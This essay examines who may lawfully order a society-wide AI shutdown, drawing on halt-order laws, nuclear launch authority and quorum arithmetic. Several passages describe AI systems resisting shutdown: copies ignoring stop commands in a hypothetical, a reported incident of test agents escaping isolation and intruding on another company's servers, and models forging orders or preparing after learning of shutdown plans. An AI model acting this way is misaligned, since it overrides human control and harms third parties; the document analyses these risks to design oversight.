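# Who may order a society-wide AI shutdown, and how that authority is designed

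## What an order to halt AI is, and the decisions it contains

A halt order is a binding instruction to stop running AI systems, stop training them or cut off access to them. Other industries have long been subject to comparable orders. The US aviation regulator, for example, grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. In June 2026 a US government order took frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day) offline for the first time, when an export-control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two of them from all users. Later that month OpenAI delayed a new model at the government's request. The legal scholar Oren Perez recounts both episodes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) and notes that OpenAI's delay rested on voluntary agreements. Such a request may have much the same effect as a halt order, but it is not one, because the company could lawfully have refused.

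The June directive applied to two models from one company. A society-wide halt would cover many developers, data centres or countries at once, and it is not settled who could order one. Several bills for an AI "kill switch" appeared in 2026. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remained unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

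### What there is to stop

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Using the weights to answer a request or take an action is called inference. Inference for millions of users needs thousands of specialised processors, housed in data centres that draw power from the grid. The data centre often belongs to a cloud company that rents out the machines. Because the weights are a file, thousands of copies of one model can run at once, in different buildings and under different governments. An AI agent also includes a program that connects the model to tools such as a browser or a payment service. That program usually runs on a different firm's servers from the model.

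Several parties can each cut off something an AI system needs to run. The developer can stop inference or close accounts, the cloud company can shut down servers, and the utility can cut the power. Perez counts six such points and finds that stopping the system at any one of them leaves something running elsewhere. After a model stops, other software may still carry out instructions it has already issued, and stopping it doesn't reverse payments already made.

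The Indian Express (2026) reported that most experts think kill switches are impractical, partly because the machines are spread over many data centres, with backup systems meant to keep work going through an outage. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutdown relatively straightforward so long as the systems are confined to data centres. The two sources disagree less than they seem to, because switching off a known building is easy enough, but it may be hard to find out which buildings a misbehaving system is running in. The same paper lists that search among the things authorities would have to prepare for.

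### Authority, capability and legitimacy

Authority is the recognised right to give a halt order, and capability is the practical means of stopping a system. Different parties usually hold them, so a halt order normally needs an addressee, the party that receives the order and must carry it out.

South Korean law lets officials demand an AI shutdown but does not give them the means to carry it out. Under the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may call on a developer or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. If the company has lost control of its system, the agency head can still demand a shutdown, but the demand will achieve nothing.

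An engineer at an electricity utility, by contrast, can already cut the power to a data centre, but no AI law in Perez's survey gives the utility the right or the duty to do so.

Legitimacy is a looser notion. An order is legitimate when the people it binds or harms have good reason to accept it as properly made. Legal authority does not guarantee this. Suppose a Korean agency head invoked the emergency power against a company to punish a critic, and the company could no longer stop its own system. The agency head would have legal authority, but the order would lack legitimacy and could not be carried out. After the June directive, Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that Congress would have to establish a proper framework if Washington meant to switch frontier models on and off. A body can also have legitimacy without legal authority or the means to shut down a system. In September 2026 Governor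 Gavin Newsom of California ordered the creation of an expert panel to study, among other things, a kill switch for advanced AI. Even if the public came to trust the panel's judgement completely, the panel could not order anyone to stop or shut down a system itself.

In one study of reported AI harms, the authority to stop a system was missing more often than the technology to do so. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 incidents and kept 1,213 for analysis. In 972 of them, nobody stopped the system. A stop was possible but absent in 632 of those, and the coding attributed 506 to a gap in legal or institutional authority and 126 to a gap in technology. That ratio depends partly on a rule that automatically counts deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which both models cited in 249 of the 506 cases. Among systems that act autonomously, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones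 30 to 5, though half of the 30 involved vehicles and only six involved software agents. The data are therefore very limited evidence about frontier models in particular, but they give some reason to doubt that granting an official the right to halt an autonomous system would be enough to get it halted.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose that at 02:00 a developer in country A finds that several thousand copies of its model, running on two cloud companies' servers in countries A, B and C, are coordinating and not responding to stop commands. The developer is unsure how serious this is. The software that relays the commands may be faulty. The copies may be exchanging messages for some harmless reason, or they may have worked out how to avoid being shut down.

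Parts of this have already happened. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI was not yet aware of the intrusion at that point, and by Perez's account it traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

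### Seven decisions

Stopping an escalator is close to a single act. Anyone present may press the red button without permission and can see at once whether it worked. But Perez describes a case in February 2026, at a station near Boston, in which riders passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button beside them. He died ten days later. This was a missed halt, a failure to stop something that needed stopping, although everyone there had the authority and the means to stop it.

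Halting an AI system at scale pulls that single act apart into at least seven decisions.

1. Someone declares the emergency, which means finding that the facts meet whatever threshold applies. At 02:00 only the developer has the facts, and it is unsure of them. Existing law often leaves this finding to the party that stands to lose by it. Under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, a company using a high-risk system must suspend it on having "reason to consider" that it presents a risk, and the company itself judges whether it has such reason.

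2. Someone gives the order. This person chooses which systems must stop, by what measure, and who the addressee is. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, list what the order-giver has to know: where the incident originates, what the least disruptive measure is that would end it, who controls that measure, and how to reach them.

3. The addressee authenticates the order, satisfying itself that the message is genuine and that the sender has the right to send it. A night manager at a cloud company in country C who receives an email in the name of a ministry in country A has every reason to hesitate. A hacker might forge a halt to knock out a rival's service. A model that writes fluent official prose might forge a message calling the halt off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, obliges a company to confirm that it has carried out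 an order but sets no procedure for checking that the order is real.

4. The addressee carries it out. In the 02:00 case the developer and both cloud companies each control a part of what must stop. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given point, and they stress that this need not be the developer of the technology or its owner.

5. Someone verifies that the systems have in fact stopped. The EU's AI Act lays down who must notify whom, but Perez finds nothing in it that requires anyone to confirm that a system has ceased to run. Where copies are already ignoring commands, their own status reports are poor evidence, and an inspector would want to look at the servers.

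6. Someone reviews the order, asking whether it was lawful and warranted. A court or legislature would normally do this afterwards. Korea's "good cause" exception in effect lets the addressee do a first review on the spot. Review before compliance costs time in a real emergency. If it comes later, whoever depended on the systems has already paid for any false halt, the stopping of AI when there was no need.

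7. Someone lifts the order, so that the systems may run again. Perez found no AI instrument with a complete account of when operation may resume.

The question of who may order a shutdown involves more than the second decision. A minister who can act only after the developer has declared an emergency depends on the developer, whatever powers the statute gives the minister. A recipient with a plausible reason to doubt an order can delay it for hours, and whoever lifts the order determines how much the halt costs.

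A halt also has to pass through the first four decisions in sequence. If, for illustration, four separate holders each act correctly and in time 90% of the time, independently of one another, the halt takes place only about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). Giving all four decisions to one person reduces the number of people who must act, but it also removes every point at which someone else could catch a mistake.

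### How far an order reaches

Orders also differ in scope. The narrowest controls are tools that companies use on their own systems. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), described a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a whole company account in an emergency. Broader orders range from halting one capability of one model to halting all frontier AI in several countries.

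| Scope of the halt | What stops | Laws and bills at this level |
|---|---|---|
| One capability | One function, while the rest of the model keeps running | China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services: a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit functions or stop the service |
| One model | Every copy of a model or system | EU AI Act: the European Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Vietnam's AI law: agencies can require a system's suspension after a serious incident |
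| One developer | Some or all of what one company offers | Korea's emergency shutdown; in the US, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act |
| One data centre | Everything running in the building, whoever owns it | None in force. California's S.B. 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to have a shutdown capability |
| One country | All frontier AI on its territory | None for running systems; US proposals cover development and construction |
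| Several countries | Frontier AI across borders | None; proposals only |

No law written for AI appears to provide for halting all AI at once. Perez examined forty instruments, including corporate policies, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop, three of those apply to a system in operation, and none provides for a halt at several sites together. He acknowledges that the list is probably not exhaustive, and it omits general emergency and trade powers, which legislatures did not write for AI but which may apply more broadly.

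Korea's emergency power comes nearest to a national halt order. Its wording doesn't cap the number of requests, so an agency head could in principle send one to every developer and provider in the country at the same time. Each would still be a separate legal request, and each recipient could plead good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that the power could meet an actual emergency, since it is spread across the whole central government with no dedicated system for using it.

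The more sweeping American proposals would restrict the building of AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set clear rules. A bill that Sanders introduced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would freeze the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. Neither measure, as described, would stop any copies in the 02:00 case. The data-centre bill does settle the seventh decision, which most shutdown texts neglect. Under the wording quoted by the Washington Examiner, only a new law can end the moratorium, and it must do so expressly.

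The broadest orders to halt AI exist only as designs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", an international arrangement that countries would build early and enforce collectively. It would have levels for different lengths of halt and kinds of AI activity. By the paper's own account, most of the world does not yet agree that such a halt is necessary.

A measure lower on the ladder is not always narrower in every respect. A Commission order against one model takes effect in all twenty-seven EU countries, while an order to close one data centre may cut off customers who have nothing to do with the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues expect broader measures to do more collateral damage. They think an agent that has escaped its containment unnoticed may call for several broad measures combined, with more coordination among the people who can shut systems down. At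 02:00 the target is a single model, which is low on the ladder, but stopping it would still require the developer, two cloud companies and, if any of them refuses, the governments of A, B and C.

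## One person's authority: the nuclear launch debate as a model

The simplest way to settle who may order an AI shutdown would be to name one person. The United States does this for nuclear weapons, which only the president may order used. The Congressional Research Service explains that the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and that neither can overrule the order. The service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a command network that supports this authority with perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

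The arrangement began as a restraint on generals. In 1945 the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the order to bomb Hiroshima, with little involvement from President Truman. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, suggests that this was a large part of why Truman took control of any further use that August. He wanted to keep the choice away from a trigger-happy commander. A National Security Council paper put the president's authority in writing in 1948.

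The president's decision is therefore both sufficient, since nobody else has to agree, and exclusive, since nobody else may order a launch. Truman's worry about generals supports exclusivity, while most of the later argument has been about sufficiency. A law on AI shutdowns could adopt either rule without the other.

### From warning to launch

If an adversary fires long-range missiles at the United States, satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once, according to Knight-Boyle. Ground stations pass the data to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon, where warning teams tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. Ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, can confirm the missiles' path about ten minutes after launch.

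If the warning looks serious, officers open an emergency conference and bring in more senior people until the president joins. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably bring in the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would brief the president on the options, and other officials would advise if asked. If the president wants to discuss a strike, the call becomes a formal decision conference. A military aide always stays near the president with a briefcase called the "football", which holds communications equipment and a book of strike plans that lawyers have already reviewed. The president can pick a plan, ask for a new one if there is time, or wait.

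A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. Detecting the attack and launching a response would use up some of that time, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide.

To give the order, the president reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code confirms the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. Officers at the Pentagon then turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which they could send within a minute. The message contains the chosen plan, the launch time, and separate sets of codes to authenticate the order and unlock the missiles.

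The crews check the launch order against a sealed card from a locked safe. On land, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50 missiles. The two officers in a crew turn their keys together, which counts as one vote, and two votes are enough to launch even if the other three crews refuse. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can call them back after that.

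The president can also start this process when no attack is under way. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers would then ask what was happening and why. He had earlier testified that the armed forces need not follow an illegal order, as PBS reported in *Ex-general says nuclear launch order can be refused* (2017). The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. The crews sit underground with no information about why the order came, so they cannot judge it themselves and have to trust that someone above them checked it.

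### What the locks and key-turners prevent

*The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) explains why a single person may be able to start a nuclear war even when two officers must turn keys to launch the weapons. The phrase "two-man rule" can mean a physical procedure that takes at least two people, a requirement that an official be present to verify the order of the person giving it, or two separate chains of command, such as one for launchers and one for warheads. None of these necessarily gives a second person a say in whether the order is wise. The American key-turners are an example of the physical procedure, and they make it harder for anyone to launch without the president.

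The same is true of permissive action links, the coded locks that the United States has used since the 1960s. A locked weapon won't work until someone enters the right code, so a thief or rogue officer can't use it. When the president orders a launch, the unlocking codes come with the order. The locks don't reduce the president's authority, and in practice they strengthen it by making subordinates less able to act on their own.

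Even the defence secretary's role is uncertain. Lewis and Tertrais cite a former Pentagon official who told the Senate that the chain of command runs through the secretary. They also cite former defence secretary William Perry, who says that the order can bypass the secretary and that the secretary has no authority to stop it. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that his office was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

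Practically all other nuclear states concentrate the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons in a single leader, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, reports that almost all claim some version of the two-person rule, and that many, unlike the United States, give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff. The details are often secret. Lewis and Tertrais list the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as countries known to use coded locks. Britain and India aren't on that list, but their weapons may still have some such control.

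### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. According to his Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017), a country that relies on deterrence must always be able to present a credible nuclear strike, even after a devastating attack, and must also ensure that nobody ever uses a weapon by accident or without authority. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet. If more officers can launch, an enemy cannot disable the arsenal by killing the president, but more people might launch by mistake. Adding locks prevents mistakes but creates more ways for a valid order to fail.

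American presidents have delegated the authority to use nuclear weapons and later taken it back. In the 1950s communications were poor and there was almost no early warning, so Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if a major attack came and they could not reach him. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968 went further and called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise them, and he did. The last formal advance permission appears to have ended in 1992. Knight-Boyle points out that better warning and communications made it possible to take the authority back.

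Feaver also warns of what he calls the paradox of control. The more tightly superiors restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to invent workarounds, which their superiors may not know about or understand. A halt procedure that looked strict on paper could fail in the same way, for example if engineers kept an unofficial way to restart servers because the official one took too long.

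### The case for one decision-maker

Defenders of sole authority start from speed. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that one person can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress, and that requiring any second approval adds delay. Her main concern is that an adversary might come to believe Washington could fail to authorise a response in time, which would weaken deterrence and make an attack more likely. On this view, requiring a second approval does harm even in years when no launch decision arises.

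Another argument for sole authority is that voters know who is responsible. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* lists presidential rather than military control of the decision as a virtue of the present system. Knight-Boyle, a critic of the system, thinks it would be democratically awkward to give a second, unelected official what amounts to a veto. She also warns that the country may be unable to respond to an attack if that official is dead, cannot be reached or disagrees.

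### The case against

Warnings can be wrong, and a president with ten minutes to decide can do little to check them. In 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pressed the wrong button and told the state's residents that a missile was coming. The agency took 38 minutes to correct this by text message, longer than a missile from Russia would have taken to arrive. The military had detected nothing and was never misled, but Feaver told the Senate that there had been "far too many close calls" in the nuclear system itself.

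A president can also be unfit to decide. The scholar Bruce Blair, interviewed for Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, said that Cold War planners assumed the top leadership would be sane because they were worried about people in the military. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any launch order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Milley gave similar instructions around January 2021. Neither man had the authority to block an order, and the officers had no duty to obey him over the president, so these improvised checks might well have failed. Ordinary accidents are also a risk. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card still in them, and the FBI later recovered it from a bin.

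The need for speed justifies sole authority far better in retaliation than in first use, and most reformers have concentrated on first use. Even the critics described by the Congressional Research Service accept that a president under nuclear attack has no time to consult Congress. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) maintains that an immediate decision is the exception, and that several people could take part in the vast majority of scenarios. When the United States considers using nuclear weapons first, it usually sets the timetable. Even under attack, the president may choose to wait. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that US forces could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, though with an appalling loss of life.

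### Proposals to add a check

The best-known proposal for a second signature followed a Senate hearing in November 2017, which Reif (2017), in *Senate Examines Launch Authority*, described as the first in Congress on the subject since 1976. Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, suggested that the defence secretary should certify that a first-use order really came from the president, and that the attorney general should certify that it was legal. Neither certificate would be needed under enemy attack. Betts and Waxman wanted to stop a reckless launch, but they also worried that officers might doubt a justified order and refuse it. Having both certificates would reassure the officers, while a missing one would give them firm legal ground for refusing.

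Whitlark replied that lawyers and defence officials are already involved in planning, and that a formal step at the moment of launch would cause delay. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017) made the conservative case that the existing system had helped deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. Knight-Boyle asks who would decide whether the country was "under attack", and so whether the certificates were necessary. The attorney general would also be certifying only that an order is lawful, and a lawful order can still be terrible. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that he worries less about a president going mad on a quiet day than about one being erratic in a war, when a strike is easier to justify legally.

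Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu instead proposed a bill that would bar a president from launching a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. *Sen Markey, Rep. Lieu Reintroduce Bill to Require Congressional Approval* (Lieu's office, 2019) defined first use as a strike made without the president determining that an enemy has already launched a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally. Because the president makes that determination, the bill would not cover a retaliatory launch on a false alarm that the president believed in good faith. Blair saw another gap, since a war can last for years and a president might make an ill-judged nuclear decision long after Congress gave its approval.

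Markey introduced the latest Senate version, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025*, on 22 January 2025 with six co-sponsors, and Lieu introduced the House version the next day. The bill-tracking site wtfvote.us (2025) shows no action on the House bill after its referral to committee. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. Senate, 2025). In May 2025 Representative Scott Peters proposed that the defence secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The Congressional Research Service also lists a weaker bill, under which the secretary would only have to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order when no war has been declared. Dumbacher thinks limits on first use are possible in principle but that the current bills are unlikely to advance. Knight-Boyle reviews the options and concludes, unhappily,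 that sole authority may be the best available system as long as the weapons exist.

Lieu also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, which his office announced on 23 July 2026 together with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas (Lieu's office, 2026, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*). The bill would let one cabinet secretary order a shutdown after consulting two other officials, even though Lieu wants to take the decision to start a nuclear war away from one person. These positions are consistent if starting a nuclear war and stopping an AI system differ in the ways that matter for who should have the authority.

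### Where launching and halting differ

A mistaken AI shutdown is far more forgivable than a mistaken nuclear launch because operators can restart a model but cannot recall a missile. However, a restart cannot undo harm done during the shutdown, such as a patient's death in a six-hour outage of a model used for ambulance dispatch. The losses also grow the longer the shutdown lasts and the more services depend on the stopped model.

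A missed halt may be the error that no one can undo. In the 02:00 case, if the copies spread to computers nobody can identify, an order given at 06:00 could be useless. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *M* the loss from a missed halt and *F* the loss from a false one. If a halt would work, it is worth ordering when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the loss from a missed halt would be twenty times as large as the loss from a false one, that threshold is about 5%. If the halt would also shut down hospitals and payment systems, making the two losses about equal, the threshold rises to about 50%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that one official might reasonably be allowed to suspend a single model on weak evidence, and should need much stronger evidence to stop everything.

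Whitlark's strongest objection to requiring a second signature, that it would weaken deterrence, has no clear counterpart in an AI shutdown. No foreign enemy holds back from attacking because it believes Washington can switch off its own AI within ten minutes. A rival might even welcome the halt. The threat of a shutdown could discourage a careless developer, but it would work just as well if the order took a day. The concern about secrecy carries over better. AI copies with access to company email might learn that people were discussing a shutdown and prepare for it, and the risk would grow with the number of people involved. That is a reason to keep the group small, but hardly to limit it to one person.

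Nuclear weapons belong to the state, and military officers launch them. Military law punishes officers who disobey a lawful order, in wartime potentially with death. Most frontier AI belongs to companies, so a president who ordered a halt would be addressing engineers outside the chain of command, some of them working in other countries, and would have no unlocking code to send them. Giving the decision to one person could make it faster without reducing the hours lost afterwards in carrying it out.

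Private ownership also removes the original reason for making authority exclusive. Truman had to prevent generals from using the bomb without him. Nobody has a comparable reason to forbid a developer from switching off its own misbehaving model, except perhaps where essential services rely on it. A president's order could be enough to halt AI while leaving developers and regulators free to act first. However, each additional person who can order a halt adds to the risk of a false one.

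Delay is dangerous in both a nuclear attack and an AI emergency. When a nuclear attack is reported but unconfirmed, no option is safe, because waiting may mean losing missiles and the means to command them, and launching may start a war over a faulty sensor. An AI shutdown may have a safe default, which is to stop first and investigate afterwards. Stopping a coding assistant for an hour costs money, but stopping software that keeps a hospital running is unsafe unless the hospital has a fallback. Someone therefore has to find out before an emergency which systems are safe to stop.

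The difference matters most when the person in charge cannot be reached. Johnson was right to worry about standing orders for a nuclear response after a president's death. A standing order to suspend an AI model if no authorised official answered within fifteen minutes would be much less frightening, because someone could reverse the suspension the next day. Advance permission therefore looks more attractive for limited AI halts than for nuclear weapons, where presidents gave it up, but it would still be a poor way to trigger a society-wide halt.

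### Which nuclear safeguards carry over

The authentication used for nuclear launches applies to AI shutdown orders with almost no change. The president's card and the crews' sealed codes let strangers verify an order in moments without discussing whether it is wise. The cloud company's night manager in the 02:00 case could verify a shutdown order in a similar way.

Preparation is also worth copying. The president has a book of strike plans because nobody can design and legally review a large operation in ten minutes, and planners revise it constantly as targets change. Officials could prepare halt orders in advance, each listing the systems to halt, the companies that must act and the services that would need a substitute. The emergency conference is another useful model because it brings the decision-maker advice without giving anyone a veto. An AI version would need people from outside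 the developer who could check the developer's account of events, much as radars check satellite warnings of an attack.

The two-person rule would protect a data centre from a disgruntled employee or an attacker who had stolen one person's credentials. But if only one manager is on duty at 02:00, a strict rule would block a valid shutdown order. The missile squadrons avoid this problem by having more crews than a launch requires. A company that wanted two people to confirm a shutdown would likewise need more than two available at any hour.

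Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, would make more sense for restarting an AI than for stopping it. When one fails, the weapon can't be used, which is usually what its designers want. A similar lock on a stop button would leave the AI running if it failed. On the restart, it would prevent anyone from quietly bringing a halted system back without authority.

A second signature like Betts and Waxman's certificates is easier to defend for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the argument from deterrence does not apply to AI. For a halt with days of warning, an official could wait for a colleague to certify that the order was lawful. In an emergency, the order could take effect at once but lapse if it was not certified within a fixed time. Knight-Boyle's question about who decides that the country is under attack would still need an answer, in this case about who decides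 that there is an emergency. If the official who wants the halt also makes that decision, they can skip the check before the order and are limited only by the deadline afterwards.

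## Requiring several people or institutions to agree

Shared authority, strictly defined, means that two or more people or institutions must agree before a halt order is valid. A law can require this through a second signature, but some other ways of involving more than one person still leave one person with all the authority.

### Ways to involve a second party

Suppose country A's law gives a role in any AI halt to both a minister and the head of a technical safety agency.

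In a joint decision, both parties must approve the halt before the cloud companies have an order to obey. Either party can prevent it by refusing or failing to respond. The nuclear two-person rule, by contrast, can still leave the decision to one person.

If the law only requires consultation, the minister must ask for the agency head's advice but can ignore it, and so still decides alone. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a cabinet secretary roughly this kind of authority. The duty to consult may still have some effect, because a minister who overrules a warning will find the decision harder to defend later.

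If confirmation comes afterwards, the minister's order takes effect at once but lapses unless the agency head approves it within a set period, such as 24 hours. The minister can therefore order a shutdown alone for that period, but a longer one needs both officials to agree.

The law can also have the agency head decide whether there is an emergency and the minister decide what to stop. Neither can halt anything alone. The agency head doesn't have to judge whether closing a data centre is justified, and the minister can't trigger their own powers by declaring an emergency.

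*The Law of the Exception* (Ferejohn and Pasquino, 2004) discusses this separation in the Roman dictatorship. The Senate would ask the consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator, who then held extraordinary powers for up to six months. This meant that one group judged whether there was an emergency and someone else received the powers. However, *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* calls the dictatorship "widely cited but ill understood" and stresses that formal rules are only one restraint on people in power. The Roman example illustrates the separation but isn't good evidence that it would work today.

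*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that about 90% of modern constitutions have emergency provisions, which it defines as rules on who can declare an emergency, when they can do so, and who then has which powers. These provisions treat the power to declare an emergency as separate from the powers that follow, though the same person can hold both.

For AI, separating the two would make it harder for a minister to use a halt against a company that had criticised the government. It would help less if the agency knew only what the developer told it. In the 02:00 case, the developer would then effectively decide whether an emergency was declared.

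### The arithmetic of a quorum

A quorum rule makes an order valid when at least *k* of *n* designated holders approve it. If each holder approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of a halt is

P(halt) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. The formula adds up the chances of getting exactly *k* approvals, exactly *k* + 1, and so on up to all *n*.

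Suppose five holders each approve a needed halt with probability 0.8 and an unneeded one with probability 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well officials would judge an AI emergency. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the chance of exactly three approvals for a needed halt is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.5%. The chance of exactly four is 41.0%, and of all five 32.8%. Adding the unrounded figures gives a 94.2% chance that the halt is approved. The last column of the table also assumes that each holder can be reached in time with probability 0.9, which lowers each one's chance of approving a needed halt to 0.72.

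| Approvals required | Needed halt happens | Unneeded halt happens | Needed halt happens if holders may be unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% | 99.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 8.1% | 98% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.86% | 86% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 0.05% | 57% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 0.001% | 19% |

Requiring three approvals instead of one cuts unneeded halts from 41% to under 1%, while needed halts fall by only about six percentage points. Unanimity is a poor choice here because it removes only the last few unneeded halts but prevents a halt in two out of three real emergencies, and in four out of five when some approvers are asleep or on a plane.

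The best quorum depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose one alarm in ten is real and a missed halt does twenty times as much harm as a false one. Requiring two approvals out of five then gives the lowest average harm per alarm, about 0.09 times the harm of a false halt, compared with 0.12 for three approvals and 0.37 for one. If the two errors are equally harmful, as they might be in a society-wide halt, three approvals are best.

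Appointing deputies helps with absences. Under the same assumptions, a 3-of-7 rule would produce a halt in 98% of real emergencies, up from 86% for 3-of-5. Unneeded halts would also rise, from about 0.6% to 1.9%, because there are more people who might be wrong.

### What a shared briefing does

These calculations depend heavily on the holders making their mistakes independently. In practice they might all read the same briefing from the developer.

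Suppose each holder still wrongly approves an unneeded halt 10% of the time, but about half of those mistakes come from a misleading briefing that convinces all five at once. All five are then fooled together 5% of the time, and otherwise each holder errs independently with a probability of about 5.3%. The 3-of-5 rule now produces an unneeded halt about 5.1% of the time, six times as often as before. Requiring all five to agree only lowers this to 5.0%, because a fourth and fifth signature add almost no protection when everyone has read the same false report.

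Falsely reassuring briefings have a similar effect. If half of each holder's failures to approve a needed halt come from a briefing that misleads everyone, the 3-of-5 rule produces a halt in 89% of real emergencies, and even the 1-of-5 rule does so in only 90%. Unanimity does better than before, at 50%, because holders who read the same briefing agree more often.

The remedy is to give the holders different evidence. One might see the developer's logs, another the cloud company's network traffic, and a third an outside evaluator's test results. Three holders who learn about the danger separately could be a better check than nine who join the same conference call. They would also need time to form their own views before hearing each other's, and in a fast emergency they might not have it.

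### Fallible organisations and the unilateralist's curse

Economists have studied the same trade-off in companies and governments. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) examine how an organisation's structure combines the errors of people who sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. They compare two extremes. In a polyarchy, several people can each approve a project on their own, so a project that one person rejects may still go ahead. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it.

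With two evaluators who each approve with probability *p*, a polyarchy accepts a project with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and a hierarchy with probability *p*². If the project is a halt and the evaluators are like the holders described above, the polyarchy would order 96% of needed halts and 19% of unneeded ones, while the hierarchy would order 64% and 1%. Neither structure is better in general, because the polyarchy orders more unneeded halts and the hierarchy misses more needed ones.

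*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), by the same two economists, extends the comparison to committees and works out how large they should be and how much consensus they should require, depending on the cost of evaluating a project. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), they had observed that enough decision-makers, suitably arranged, could reach perfect decisions however fallible each one was, as long as their judgements were better than random. The cost of evaluation prevents this. With the original probabilities, for example, a committee of 15 that needed eight votes to act would order 99.6% of needed halts and only 0.003% of unneeded ones, but eight competent members would have to be available at 02:00.

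Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, compares this with a theorem about building a reliable machine from unreliable parts. The theorem requires an infinite number of components, which to an economist means an infinite cost, so he doesn't think it is very useful for understanding real organisations. For AI halts, the supply of independent judgments may run out before the money does, because there are only so many separate sources of information about one company's model.

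Letting one approval suffice creates a danger that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone. Even if all of them want what is best for the group, the action will happen more often than it should if each acts on their own judgement, because it takes only one person who overestimates its benefits. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, opens with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much.

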